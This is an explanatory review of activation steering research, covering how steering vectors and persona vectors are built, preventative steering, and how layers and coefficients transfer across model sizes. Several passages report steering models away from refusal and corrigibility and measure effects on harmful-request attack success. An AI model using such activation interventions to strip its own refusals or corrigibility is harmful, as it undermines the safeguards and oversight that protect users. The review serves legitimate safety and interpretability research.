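# Do activation steering results from small open models hold for frontier-scale models?

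## How activation steering works and which models it has been tested on

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by altering its internal activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, without changing its weights. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares steering with two more familiar ways of adapting a trained model: fine-tuning, which changes the weights, and prompting, which changes the input. Steering needs no retraining, and its effect ends when the operator switches it off. Safety researchers use it to study and control traits such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making things up).

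Most published evidence comes from models that have about 7 to 70 billion parameters and are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their weights. The systems that matter most for safety are larger, and their developers mostly keep the weights private.

### Adding a vector to the residual stream

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a vector called the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector and adds its result to it, and after the last layer the model converts the vector into a prediction of the next token. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide, while Qwen2.5 7B has 28 layers and a width of 3,584 (Raj 2026, *How Far Can You Steer?*).

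Because layers communicate by addition, an outsider with the weights can add something too. The basic method starts with two contrasting sets of text, say sycophantic answers and candid ones. The researcher runs the model on both, records the residual stream at one layer, averages within each set and subtracts:

v = (average of h over the first set) − (average of h over the second set)

Here h is the residual stream at that layer and v is the steering vector. While the model generates new text, the researcher adds a multiple of v at the chosen layer:

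h′ = h + αv

The coefficient α sets the steering strength, and a negative α steers in the opposite direction. Every later layer then processes the altered residual stream. Averaging matters because features the two sets share, such as topic or format, roughly cancel when one average is subtracted from the other. The method assumes that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. Ostermann and colleagues claim only that this approximation is stable enough for interventions to work, not that it holds for every concept or layer.

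*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced Activation Addition, an early and cruder form of steering that builds a vector from a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". When added at the best layer, a vector for weddings made GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019, mention weddings in more than 90% of completions, compared with about 2% without steering.

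A steering vector made from one pair of prompts is noisy. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) used hundreds of pairs. Both prompts in a pair contained the same multiple-choice question and differed only in the final token, the answer letter. The researchers averaged the differences between the activations at that letter and added the result at every position after the user's prompt. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, adding the vector for corrigibility (accepting correction or modification by humans) raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. Adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowered the average probability of the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60, instead of raising it.

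Later methods mostly refine how to find v and still add it in the same way. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, group Activation Addition, Contrastive Activation Addition and persona vectors together because all of them apply the same constant push. They think this constancy is a weakness. When they measured how a written instruction changes the activations of Llama-3.2-3B, they found strong shifts at some tokens and almost none at others. They suspect this mismatch is part of the reason steering often does worse than prompting.

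### What the experiments measure

A steering experiment has to measure three things, because a large enough push will change any model's output. The first is the target behaviour, which researchers measure by the probability the model gives to certain multiple-choice answers or by having another model score its free text. The second is coherence, or whether the output still reads as sensible language. The third is capability, usually measured by accuracy on a general benchmark such as MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

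Early toxicity tests by Turner and colleagues showed a trade-off between reducing toxicity and keeping text fluent. Steering the 6.7-billion-parameter model OPT reduced its toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112 but raised a measure of disfluency from 8.9 to 13.8. On LLaMA-3-8B, which was less toxic to begin with, the toxicity score fell only from 0.114 to 0.108, with almost no loss of fluency.

Claims that steering is harmless need to be checked against the test's scoring scale. Panickssery and colleagues reported no significant effect on MMLU, but they used a two-option version of the test, in which guessing earns 0.50. The unsteered 13B model averaged 0.63, and subtracting the hallucination vector lowered its score to 0.57, a loss of nearly half its margin above chance.

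Raj measured the trade-off between changing a model's behaviour and preserving its abilities. For each of seven behaviours in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, he chose the coefficient with the largest behavioural gain whose estimated loss on three benchmarks stayed within a fixed limit, then tested it unchanged on fresh questions. With a limit of one percentage point, only 37.5% of the non-zero settings still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit. This rose to 72.7% at three points and 76.8% at five. These models therefore have a range of coefficients strong enough to change behaviour but too weak to wreck the output, though it is easy to overestimate that range from the data used to find it. Some settings that passed also damaged abilities outside the three benchmarks.

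In Raj's controls, random vectors of equal length and vectors built from shuffled labels had much less effect than the real steering vectors, which suggests that the effect doesn't come from the size of the vector alone.

Coefficients do not compare well between papers. A coefficient of 2 means little without the length of v and the typical length of the residual stream at that layer, and the stream's length changes with depth and architecture. Raj therefore reports relative strength, the length of the added vector divided by the average length of the unsteered stream:

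relative strength = |α| × ‖v‖ / (average of ‖h‖)

Many papers give only α.

### Persona vectors

The work most often cited in discussions of steering for safety is Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues in the company's fellows program. A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait, and the team's contribution was to automate its extraction, so that a user supplies only the name of a trait and a description of it. Later groups have rebuilt the pipeline many times, with small variations. It runs as follows:

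1. From the description, a language model writes pairs of opposed system prompts (standing instructions to the model), one asking for the trait and one asking for its opposite. It also writes questions likely to bring the trait out and a scoring guide. *Neural Transparency* (2025) used five pairs of prompts, written by Claude Haiku 3.5.
2. The target model answers the questions under every system prompt. For Llama-3.2-3B, the target in *Neural Transparency*, that came to 400 responses.
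3. A judge, usually GPT-4.1-mini, scores each response from 0 to 100 for the trait. Responses that should show the trait stay in the set only if they score about 50 or more, and their counterparts only if they score below that. The filter in *Persona Matters* (2026) also requires at least 50 for coherence.
4. At each layer, the researcher averages the residual stream over all the tokens of the surviving responses, one average for each side, and subtracts. The difference is the persona vector for that layer.
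5. A layer still has to be chosen. In Qwen2.5-7B the experiments of *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) settled on layer 20 of 28, because it gave stable and interpretable effects.

Adding or subtracting the vector during generation steers the model. The vector can also be used to monitor the model without altering its computation, since the projection of the residual stream onto the vector measures how strongly the trait is active. Anthropic found that this projection rises before the model starts its answer, so it predicts which persona the model will adopt. A similar projection, applied to training data, flags samples likely to instil a trait. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations, the samples that activated the sycophancy vector most strongly also induced the most sycophancy in a model trained on them, and an AI judge had missed some of the flagged material.

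Preventative steering, which Anthropic compares to a vaccine, is unusual because it steers a model towards an unwanted trait during training to stop the model from acquiring it. For example, a developer who must fine-tune on data that tends to make a model sycophantic adds the sycophancy vector during training and removes it afterwards. Because the vector already pushes the model towards sycophancy, training shifts the weights less in that direction.

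### Results on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B

Anthropic tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, focusing on evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Injecting the vector for each trait produced the corresponding behaviour. Subtracting a vector after harmful fine-tuning reversed the change in character but also made the model less capable, whereas preventative steering lowered MMLU scores little or not at all.

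In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, a September 2025 post, Chen and Arditi later measured that contrast on Qwen2.5-7B. They taught the model 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, which raised its accuracy on those facts from about 6% to 93% but also made it more prone to hallucinate. They then looked for the steering coefficient that would return the hallucination score to its original level of about 20 out of 100. Subtracting the vector during generation required a coefficient of 2.0 and left accuracy on the new facts at 37%. Preventative steering required a coefficient of 1.25, left accuracy at 79%, and did not lower the MMLU score.

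Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) also report figures for Llama in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They ran the unmodified extraction pipeline for sycophancy and hallucination on both original models and on Qwen2.5-14B. Fine-tuning on trait data raised trait expression from 4–34% to 89–100%. Subtracting the vector from models that had not been fine-tuned on trait data pushed the trait below 6% in every case. Coherence stayed above 89% except for hallucination on Llama, where it fell to 40% at the highest coefficient. Preventative steering left coherence flat and moved MMLU by at most 2.1 points within any sweep, which agrees with Anthropic's results.

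But it only partly suppressed the traits. Hallucination stayed at 70% or above on every model, even at a coefficient of 3. Tang and colleagues steered one layer, while Chen and Arditi steered all of them. This and the different training data may explain much of the difference in results.

The same audit also tested whether steering changes how often models comply with harmful requests, which MMLU does not measure. On HarmBench, a set of such requests, preventative steering against hallucination cut the share of successful attacks from 61.0% to 22.0% on Llama and from 72.3% to 4.4% on Qwen2.5-7B. The steering may largely have undone damage from the hallucination data, which had eroded the models' refusals. Steering against sycophancy produced small, inconsistent shifts, and attacks on Llama succeeded slightly more often (8.2% to 11.9%). Each figure comes from a single run, so the small shifts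 could be noise.

The pipeline fails on some traits and models. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tested 53 traits on Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They labelled a trait steerable if the model showed little of it by default and the vector amplified it. By that test, 28 traits were steerable in Qwen3-8B and 18 in gpt-oss-20b. Most of the others were already strong without steering, including all nine traits related to carrying out tasks as an agent, such as resourcefulness. The two models come from different developers and were trained differently, and gpt-oss-20b also served as the judge, so the drop from 28 to 18 can't be attributed to model size.

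### The models behind the evidence

The landmark studies mostly used small models, and newer studies have not used much larger ones. One partial exception is *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025), which tested the contrastive method on models with up to 70 billion parameters, but from a model family dating to 2023.

| Year | Study | Models | Parameters | Contribution |
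|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (history) | Turner and colleagues | GPT-2-XL; OPT and LLaMA-3 in a later version | 1.5B; 6.7B and 8B | Steering from one pair of prompts |
| 2023 (history) | Panickssery and colleagues | Llama 2 Chat | 7B, 13B | Averaging over many pairs |
| 2025 | *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* | Llama 2 | 7B, 13B, 70B | One method across three sizes |
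| 2025 | Anthropic | Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 | 7B, 8B | Automated persona vectors |
| 2026 | Zeng and colleagues | Qwen3, gpt-oss | 8B, 20B | Map of 53 traits |
| 2026 | Raj | Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen2.5 | 7B to 8B | Steering under capability budgets |
| 2026 | Tang and colleagues | Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 | 7B, 8B, 14B | Safety side effects |

Researchers have also steered larger models. Experiments on the Assistant Axis, a direction tied to a model's default helpful character, included models with up to 70 billion parameters. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes taking the standard difference of means at layer 40 of a network with about 80 layers, more than twice as many as Qwen2.5-7B has.

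Such cases are rare partly because the experiments take a lot of compute. Zeng and colleagues estimate that a full sweep of layers and coefficients takes around 10 GPU-hours per trait, even on small models. Software is another obstacle. Large models have to run split across many processors, and *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the common open-source steering libraries do not yet support this at scale.

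The size gap between the models in the table and the frontier is hard to quantify because developers seldom publish parameter counts for closed models, including the Claude models that Anthropic has steered internally. Even a published count can be ambiguous. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, because it is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token through a few of many sub-networks. No steering study has established which figure to compare with a 70-billion-parameter model that uses all of its weights for every token. "Frontier-scale" is therefore best taken as a loose label for the largest and most capable systems of the day.

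### Four things that might transfer

A claim that steering results "transfer" to larger models could be about the vector, the settings, the method for finding a vector, or the general conclusion, and the evidence for each is different.

A steering vector is a list of numbers added to a model's activations. It can still work after further training of the same network. Panickssery and colleagues steered the chat version of Llama 2 7B with vectors taken from the base version, most successfully between layers 10 and 15. A vector cannot be added directly to a model whose activations have a different length. For example, a vector of 3,584 numbers must be translated before it can be added to a residual stream of 4,096.

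A steering vector can carry over to a new use even when its settings, the layer and the coefficient, do not. In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), ready-made vectors for critical roles such as a sceptic or a judge reduced sycophancy 68% as much as a purpose-built vector in a Gemma model and 98% as much in a Qwen model, but the coefficients needed tuning for each task. Tang and colleagues had no published layer for Qwen2.5-14B, so they used about the same relative depth as in the 7B model, going from layer 20 of 28 to layer 34 of 48. They warn that this guess may have weakened the effect.

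Most people who expect persona vectors to work at the frontier are probably relying on the recipe, the procedure that extracts a new vector for each model. The recipe still works well with some substitutions. In tests on LLaMA-3-8B, *PERSONA* (2026) reports a personality score of 9.60 when a Claude model wrote the contrasting prompts and 8.93 when a Qwen model of about one billion parameters wrote them. But the recipe can fail if the target model refuses to produce the responses it requires. When Zeng and colleagues asked gpt-oss-20b for "evil" responses, it refused, leaving one side of the subtraction empty. They instead extracted the vector from a fine-tuned variant and added it to the original model, which requires being able to fine-tune the model as well as read its activations. Stronger safety training could make this failure more common in frontier models, though two models are too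 few to show a trend.

A general conclusion, such as that preventative steering reduces capability less than subtracting the vector afterwards, could hold for a frontier model even if every vector and setting had to be found again, or fail there even if extraction worked perfectly. The easiest way to test such a conclusion is to check whether it holds across small models from different families, and the results so far are mixed. In the audit by Tang and colleagues, MMLU scores stayed stable under preventative steering on all three models. Sycophancy steering had inconsistent effects on HarmBench, where successful attacks rose on Llama-3.1-8B, fell on Qwen2.5-7B and ended where they had started on Qwen2.5-14B.

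## How layers and coefficients change with model size

Repeating a steering experiment on a larger model requires choosing a new layer and coefficient. For example, a persona vector might work at layer 20 with a coefficient of 2 in a 7-billion-parameter model. In a 70-billion-parameter model, even with a newly extracted vector, layer 20 is proportionally much closer to the start of the network, and a coefficient of 2 may be far too strong or have almost no effect. A poor choice of layer or coefficient can make a steerable model look unsteerable and distort comparisons between model sizes.

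### Why a raw coefficient has no fixed meaning

The effect of a given coefficient depends on the length of the residual stream h, which usually grows with depth because every layer adds to it. In a simple estimate from *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025), each of L layers adds an independent vector of length 1, so the average squared length after L layers is L and the stream is about √L long. By this estimate, the stream is about 1.6 times as long at the end of an 80-layer model as at the end of a 32-layer one. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) explains that the stream grows faster when a layer's output points partly in the stream's current direction.

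The measured growth of the residual stream's norm varies a lot between models. Across the layers analysed in *Intrinsic Structure* (2026), the norm grew by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports a rise of about a hundredfold, from 9.26 at layer 0 to 941.86 at layer 31. The paper labels the model LLaMA-3.2-1B, but that model has only 16 layers, so the figures probably belong to another model.

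The stream's length can also jump within a few layers. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) describes steering with sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, which are directions found by a separate network trained to break activations into many rarely active, often interpretable parts. In a 2-billion-parameter model, the stream's length rose from about 75 at layer 22 to about 188 at layer 24. The same set of coefficients therefore steered about 2.5 times as strongly at layer 24, and the output became incoherent. At layer 36 of a 9-billion-parameter model, most features needed coefficients larger than any in the set.

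Model size doesn't reliably predict the stream's length either. Doubling the number of entries in the stream makes it √2 times as long if the typical entry stays the same size. But the steering vector also has twice as many entries and may lengthen by a similar factor. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, compared 17 open-weight models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. Across the Qwen3 models, neither the stream's length nor the vector's rose steadily with size. Their ratio ‖v‖/‖h‖ ranged from 0.12 to 0.27, so the same coefficient made a change more than twice as large, relative to the stream, in one model as in another.

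When Wu and colleagues used raw coefficients, steered at one fixed layer and measured the probability of the first target token, steering seemed to get steadily stronger from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Correcting any one of those three choices removed this false trend.

Different conventions for scaling v also make coefficients harder to compare. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports working coefficients of 8 to 14 on a Llama model and 200 to 1,200 on a Gemma model under the same protocol. The paper attributes most of the gap to how the two sets of SAE features are scaled. However, its printed formula already divides each feature by its own length, which should cancel that difference. The lengths of the two residual streams may therefore explain more of the gap.

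Growth with depth is not universal in newer models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a design that divides the running sum by the square root of the number of terms in it:

xₙ = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / √n

Here xₙ is the residual stream after n sublayers (attention or feed-forward blocks) and each h is one sublayer's output. If the outputs are independent and equally long, the stream keeps roughly the same length, although in practice it can be shorter in the early layers. A vector added with a given raw coefficient should then be about equally large relative to the stream at most depths. The added vector still loses influence in later layers, because each rescaling shrinks it along with the rest of the stream.

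### From relative strength to a turning angle

Relative strength, |α|‖v‖/‖h‖, corrects for the lengths of both vectors. It also helps determine how far the added vector turns the residual stream, which matters because later layers respond mostly to the stream's direction. Before each attention or feed-forward block reads the stream, the model normalises the block's copy to a standard length, so doubling h leaves the block's input unchanged.

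Suppose v is orthogonal to h, meaning at right angles to it. Then h and αv are the two short sides of a right-angled triangle, and the steered stream h′ is the long side. The angle θ between h and h′ is

θ = arctan(|α|‖v‖ / ‖h‖)

which is the arctangent of the relative strength. An added vector of length 10 turns a stream of length 50 by arctan(0.2), or about 11 degrees. The same vector turns a stream of length 200 by arctan(0.05), or about 3 degrees. Turning the longer stream by 11 degrees takes an added vector of length 40.

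At small relative strengths, the angle is nearly proportional to the coefficient, but it levels off as the coefficient grows. A relative strength of 1 gives 45 degrees, a relative strength of 4 gives 76 degrees, and no finite coefficient reaches 90 degrees.

Steering vectors are seldom exactly orthogonal to the stream. If r is the relative strength and φ the angle between αv and h, the formula becomes

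tan θ = r sin φ / (1 + r cos φ)

With r = 0.2 and φ = 60 degrees, the stream turns by 9 degrees, instead of the 11 degrees it would turn if the steering vector were orthogonal to it, because part of the vector only lengthens the stream. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to orthogonal, but a steering vector isn't random, so the researcher should measure its angle to the stream.

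The length of the stream still matters after the steered layer. Normalisation affects only the copy that each block reads, so the stream itself keeps its full length and later layers keep adding to it. If they neither amplify nor cancel the steering vector, its share of the stream shrinks. In Qwen3-8B-Base, the stream grew by a factor of 4.4, which would reduce a relative steering strength of 0.2 to about 0.045. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* offers a related guess about why steering weakened in larger Llama 2 models, which is that their extra computation drowns out the vector.

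### How strength affects the output

The turning angle describes the push but not its effect on the text. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) works out that effect for a simplified language model, in which each context has its own freely learned representation and a single linear map turns that representation into next-token probabilities. The paper builds the steering vector in the usual way.

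For each token z, let M(z) be its average log-probability after contexts that show the target concept, minus its average log-probability after the contrasting contexts. Steering then multiplies the token's probability p(z) by a factor that depends on M(z):

new probability of z = p(z) × exp(αM(z)) / S

where S is the number that makes all the new probabilities add up to 1.

As the steering coefficient α increases, a token gains probability only while its M(z) is above the average of M under the steered probabilities. That average rises with α, so most tokens gain probability at first and then lose it. Tokens outside the target concept peak earlier than tokens inside it. Only the tokens with the highest M(z) keep gaining, and they eventually take all the probability. The total probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve.

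Taimeskhanov and colleagues also derived the cost. Cross-entropy, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rises for small α by about

½ × (average variance of M) × α²

so halving a small coefficient cuts the damage to about a quarter. The formula has no term proportional to α itself because the simplified model starts out fitting its training data perfectly. Any push, in either direction, makes it worse.

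At very large coefficients, the steering vector is much larger than the rest of the residual stream. After normalisation, the transformer's output converges to what the steering vector would produce alone, regardless of the prompt, so raising the coefficient further does little extra damage.

The tests of these predictions covered eleven models, from a few million to several billion parameters. At each steering strength α, a judge model checked 32 completions for each of 12 prompts for the concept. The share of completions containing it mostly followed an S-shaped curve as α increased, except where punctuation marks became the most likely tokens and the text degenerated. Cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text was U-shaped around α = 0 in every model. These shapes seem likely to hold in larger models, since they appeared across a wide range of sizes, but the theory does not predict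 the α at which a particular model will peak or collapse.

In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 1.4 million steered responses from Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B, covering 150 concepts and 50 prompts. A judge model labelled each response as under-steered, successful or over-steered. In every model, the success rate rose and then fell as the coefficient increased. Some concepts went from under-steered to over-steered within a small range of coefficients, while others had a wide usable range. Between 11% and 23% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model and method.

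Fan and colleagues compared the difference of averages with a vector taken from a probe, which is a trained classifier. On the Qwen and Gemma models, the probe vector needed a coefficient roughly 20 times larger than the difference of averages did for a comparable effect. On the Llama model, the probe vector worked at coefficients more than 20 times smaller than on the other two models. These are raw coefficients, so differences in vector and stream length probably account for part of the spread. All three models have between 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, so coefficients can differ twentyfold between models of similar size.

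### Calibrating the coefficient

The obvious remedy is to measure the stream first. The researcher runs the model on a small set of ordinary prompts, records the average length of the stream at the layer to be steered, picks a target relative strength r and computes

α = r × (average of ‖h‖) / ‖v‖

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) scales the steering vector at each token by the current norm of that token's residual stream. It tests relative strengths from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 on three models. Scaling per token avoids over-steering tokens with small norms, which scaling by a single average norm can't do.

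The first token can distort the average length used to set the coefficient. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) reports a spike at that position of 11 times the reference length at layer 7 of Gemma-3-12B. If the other nine tokens of a ten-token prompt had ordinary lengths, such a spike would double the average and make the coefficient twice as large as intended for most of the text. Leaving the first token out of the average solves the problem.

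Scaling by stream length can also mislead if researchers treat r = 1 as a natural unit. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) measured a Qwen model that handles images and text. At layers 22 to 24, its stream was 244 to 391 long on average, while the differences between the contrasting sets of examples were only 33 to 59 long. A vector as long as the stream (r = 1) would have been about seven times as long as these differences. The paper therefore scales by the length of the steering vector. Either convention works if researchers also report the relative strength, which in this model was about 0.14 to 0.15 for an unscaled vector.

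An informal test applied norm-based calibration to instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, steering them towards and away from refusing harmful requests at layers between 40% and 90% of depth. The push at each layer was the residual stream's average norm divided by the square root of its width, or about 1.6% of that norm for a width of 4,096. All four models collapsed at three times this strength. This agreement suggests that the calibration removed much of the difference between families, but the test covered only one behaviour and a coarse set of strengths.

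Equal relative strength does not guarantee an equal effect, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. In Raj's experiments, the effect varied several-fold between layers. Raj steered one behaviour at seven depths, always at a relative strength of 0.20, and measured the change in other behaviours. The average change was about 0.036 near 42% of depth and only 0.006 to 0.016 at the other six depths.

Relative strength predicted damage better. Across 56 settings, Raj found a rank correlation of 0.82 between relative strength and the rise in prediction error on Wikipedia text. A correlation of 1 would mean the two always rise together. Within single models, the correlation ranged from 0.56 in Llama 2 to 0.91 in Llama 3.1.

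Researchers can also calibrate steering strength by its effect. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) studied steering resistance, a model's return to its original task while the steering vector is still being added. They needed distractions of comparable difficulty, so for each SAE feature they looked for the strength at which a judge gave the model's first attempt at the question an average score of 30 out of 100. Using one strength for all features of Llama-3.3-70B had reduced some responses to gibberish and barely affected others.

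For one of his controls, Raj measured a vector's effect differently, by how much it changed the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts. He adjusted random vectors until their effect matched that of the real steering vector. Researchers could use the same measure to match steering effects across model sizes, though Raj used it only within a model.

### Where in the network to steer

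Layer numbers also need converting, usually to relative depth. The table separates layers that performed best in a comparison from layers that researchers chose without one. Studies count layers slightly differently, which can shift a percentage by a few points.

| Model | Parameters | Relative depth | Basis for the layer | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 7B, 13B, 70B | about 40% | Sweep of every layer, for refusal | *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* |
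| Llama 2 Chat | 7B | 35–42% | Sweep, seven behaviours | Raj |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B | 39–52% | Sweep, seven behaviours | Raj |
| Mistral | 7B | 42–48% | Sweep, seven behaviours | Raj |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B | 63–70% | Sweep, seven behaviours | Raj |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | about 80% | Best of 40%, 60% and 80% | Wu and colleagues |
| Gemma 2 | 2B, 9B | 62% | Picked to match depth across models | McKenzie and colleagues |
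| Gemma 2 | 27B | 48% | Better of two layers tried | McKenzie and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B | 59% | Picked to match depth across models | McKenzie and colleagues |
| Llama 3.3 | 70B | 41% | Picked for the quality of results | McKenzie and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5 | 14B | 71% | Carried over from the 7B model | Tang and colleagues |

The Llama 2 sweep is the most direct evidence that the best relative depth for steering carries over between model sizes. Steering refusal worked best at about 40% of depth in all three models, which is around layer 13 of 32 in the 7B model and layer 32 of 80 in the 70B model. Layer 13 of the 70B model is at only 16% of its depth. The best layers for steering towards and away from refusal were two apart in the 7B model, one apart in the 13B model and the same in the 70B model. In Raj's separate sweep of the 7B model, which covered more behaviours, layers 11 to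 13 worked best.

In these results, the best layer depends more on model family than on size. Raj swept four models with similar parameter counts, and the best layers in Qwen2.5-7B were much later than in the other three. The persona-vector experiments described earlier also used a late layer in Qwen2.5-7B, layer 20 of 28. A rule of thumb based on Llama would have put the vector eight or nine layers too early.

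The 80% figure for Qwen3 needs some caution because it was the deepest option in the grid Wu and colleagues searched. They also tested whether steering with vectors for concepts such as Paris raised the probability of related words, whereas Raj scored choices between two answers. Late layers may have an advantage in Wu's test because they are closer to the final conversion into tokens. Taimeskhanov and colleagues likewise found that very strong steering produced words more closely tied to the concept at middle to late layers than at early ones.

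The steering-resistance rows are weak evidence that larger models need earlier steering. The steering layer is at 62% of depth in the smaller Gemma model and 48% in the larger one, and at 59% and 41% in the Llama models, but the reasons for these choices mostly don't support a general trend. For Gemma-2-27B, SAE features existed only for layers 10, 22 and 34, so McKenzie and colleagues could not match their 60% target. They tried layers 22 and 34 and kept layer 22 because it showed more steering resistance. For Llama-3.3-70B, they had features trained on layer 50, at 62.5% of depth, but got better results by adding them at layer 33. Both decisions may have suited the experiment, but neither came from a sweep that could locate the best layer for steering in general.

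Even in a full sweep, the layer that scores best can depend on how steering strength is set. Raj first scanned every layer at coefficients of −1 and 1, then tried nine coefficients at each of the nine layers around the best one. The Llama 2 study scaled its vectors to their own average length, not to the length of the residual stream. Neither sweep held strength constant relative to the residual stream, so a layer may have scored best partly because the same coefficient caused a larger relative change there. Relative strength may also have differed between the three Llama 2 sizes, which complicates the study's finding that larger models were harder to steer.

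### Choosing settings for a new model

Within a family, the relative depth of the best layer in a smaller model is a reasonable starting point for a larger one, provided that layer was found by a sweep and the target behaviour is similar. For example, if layer 13 worked best in a 32-layer Llama model, a researcher could start at layer 32 of an 80-layer one and test several layers on either side. Between families, the best layer could be anywhere from about 35% to 80% of depth, so the evidence supports little more than avoiding the first third of the network.

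Relative strength is also worth reusing in a larger model, but only as the centre of a new coefficient search. Suppose α = 2 works in a small model where ‖v‖ = 10 and the average ‖h‖ is 100, so the relative strength is 2 × 10 / 100 = 0.2. If the larger model has ‖v‖ = 15 and an average ‖h‖ of 300, the matching coefficient is 0.2 × 300 / 15 = 4. Copying α = 2 would give half the intended relative strength, and a researcher could easily mistake the weaker result for evidence that the larger model is harder to steer.

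Layer and strength settings can fail when copied unchanged between models, even if they are expressed in relative units. Wu and colleagues steered five Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters at two-thirds of depth, using a vector with the same norm as the residual stream. The share of concepts that passed their controls varied erratically with model size: 0.50, 0.88, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25. When they chose the layer and strength separately for each model on one group of concepts and tested them on another, the shares were 0.71, 1.00, 0.79, 0.79 and 0.75, and the erratic pattern largely disappeared. The second analysis used more concepts, so the two sets of numbers are not exactly comparable.

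Researchers also have to measure the upper limit of the usable range on the new model. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the coefficient at which the output starts to degenerate, then searching below it for one that keeps the loss of quality within a set limit, much as Raj did. Fan and colleagues reduced the work of such searches by training a classifier that uses the model's activations during the first few tokens to predict whether a steering attempt will be too weak, successful or too strong. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the classifier scored about 0.80 for familiar concepts and 0.72 for new ones. Their test held out concepts but not whole models, so a researcher working on a much larger model will probably need to generate and label new examples before relying on the classifier.

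## Experiments that steer several sizes of the same model family

Models in one family usually share an architecture and most of their training data, so comparing their sizes removes many of the differences that make settings hard to transfer between families. The results so far conflict. Larger models were harder to steer in Llama 2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. In Pythia they were, if anything, slightly easier to steer, and in the original LLaMA models the result depends on the score. None of the models compared has more than 70 billion parameters, so even a consistent trend would have to be extrapolated far beyond the tested sizes to apply to frontier-scale models.

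### Refusal in Llama 2

*Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* compares the 7B, 13B and 70B chat models. Each test question offers two answers. For example, when asked for help with stealing money, the model must choose between a refusal and a cheerful list of tips. The researchers measured how often each model picked the refusal, then added or subtracted the refusal vector at one layer at a time and recorded the change. A model's score is the change at its most responsive layer.

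This peak effect fell as the models grew. The paper fits a curve to it, where x is the number of parameters in billions and y is the peak effect:

y = 0.081 + 2.4 × exp(−0.42x)

At 7 billion parameters, the second term is 2.4 × exp(−2.94), or about 0.13, which makes y about 0.21. The formula gives about 0.09 at 13 billion and 0.08 at 70 billion. If y is a share of answers, steering moved the smallest model by about 21 percentage points and the largest by about 8.

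Three models are too few to test this formula, even though it looks like a scaling law. It has three adjustable numbers: the floor (0.081), the height (2.4) and the rate of decline (0.42). A curve of this kind can pass exactly through any three points that fall steeply and then level off, so a good fit was guaranteed and isn't evidence that the decline is exponential. A test would need a fourth model that wasn't used in the fitting.

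Other curves fit the same three values equally well but give very different effects for larger models. For example, a parabola in the logarithm of model size reaches its lowest point near 31 billion parameters and climbs to about 0.55 at 405 billion, where the exponential gives 0.08. There is no reason to believe the parabola, but three points can't rule it out. The exponential also fails for small models, since it gives a peak effect of about 1.66 at 1 billion parameters and a share of answers can't change by more than 1.

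Nearly all of the fitted decline, 0.117 out of 0.127, happens between 7 and 13 billion parameters. Between 13 and 70 billion, a more than fivefold increase, the fitted value drops by only 0.01. The trend therefore depends heavily on the 7B model. If that model is unusually easy to steer on refusal questions, little of the relationship with size remains.

The Llama 2 researchers also did not report the steering strength relative to the residual stream or search for the best coefficient at each model size. Their study lists using a larger steering vector, or adding the same vector at several layers, as future work. Steering moved the 70B model less than the 7B under one way of setting the strength, but a stronger vector might have moved it as far.

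Steering away from refusal worked better than steering towards it at all three sizes. The paper attributes this to safety training, which had already pushed the chat models close to maximum refusal and so left more room in the other direction. If the 70B model refused more often than the 7B before steering, its refusal rate had less room to rise, which would make steering towards refusal look weaker. This would not explain a weaker effect when steering away from refusal.

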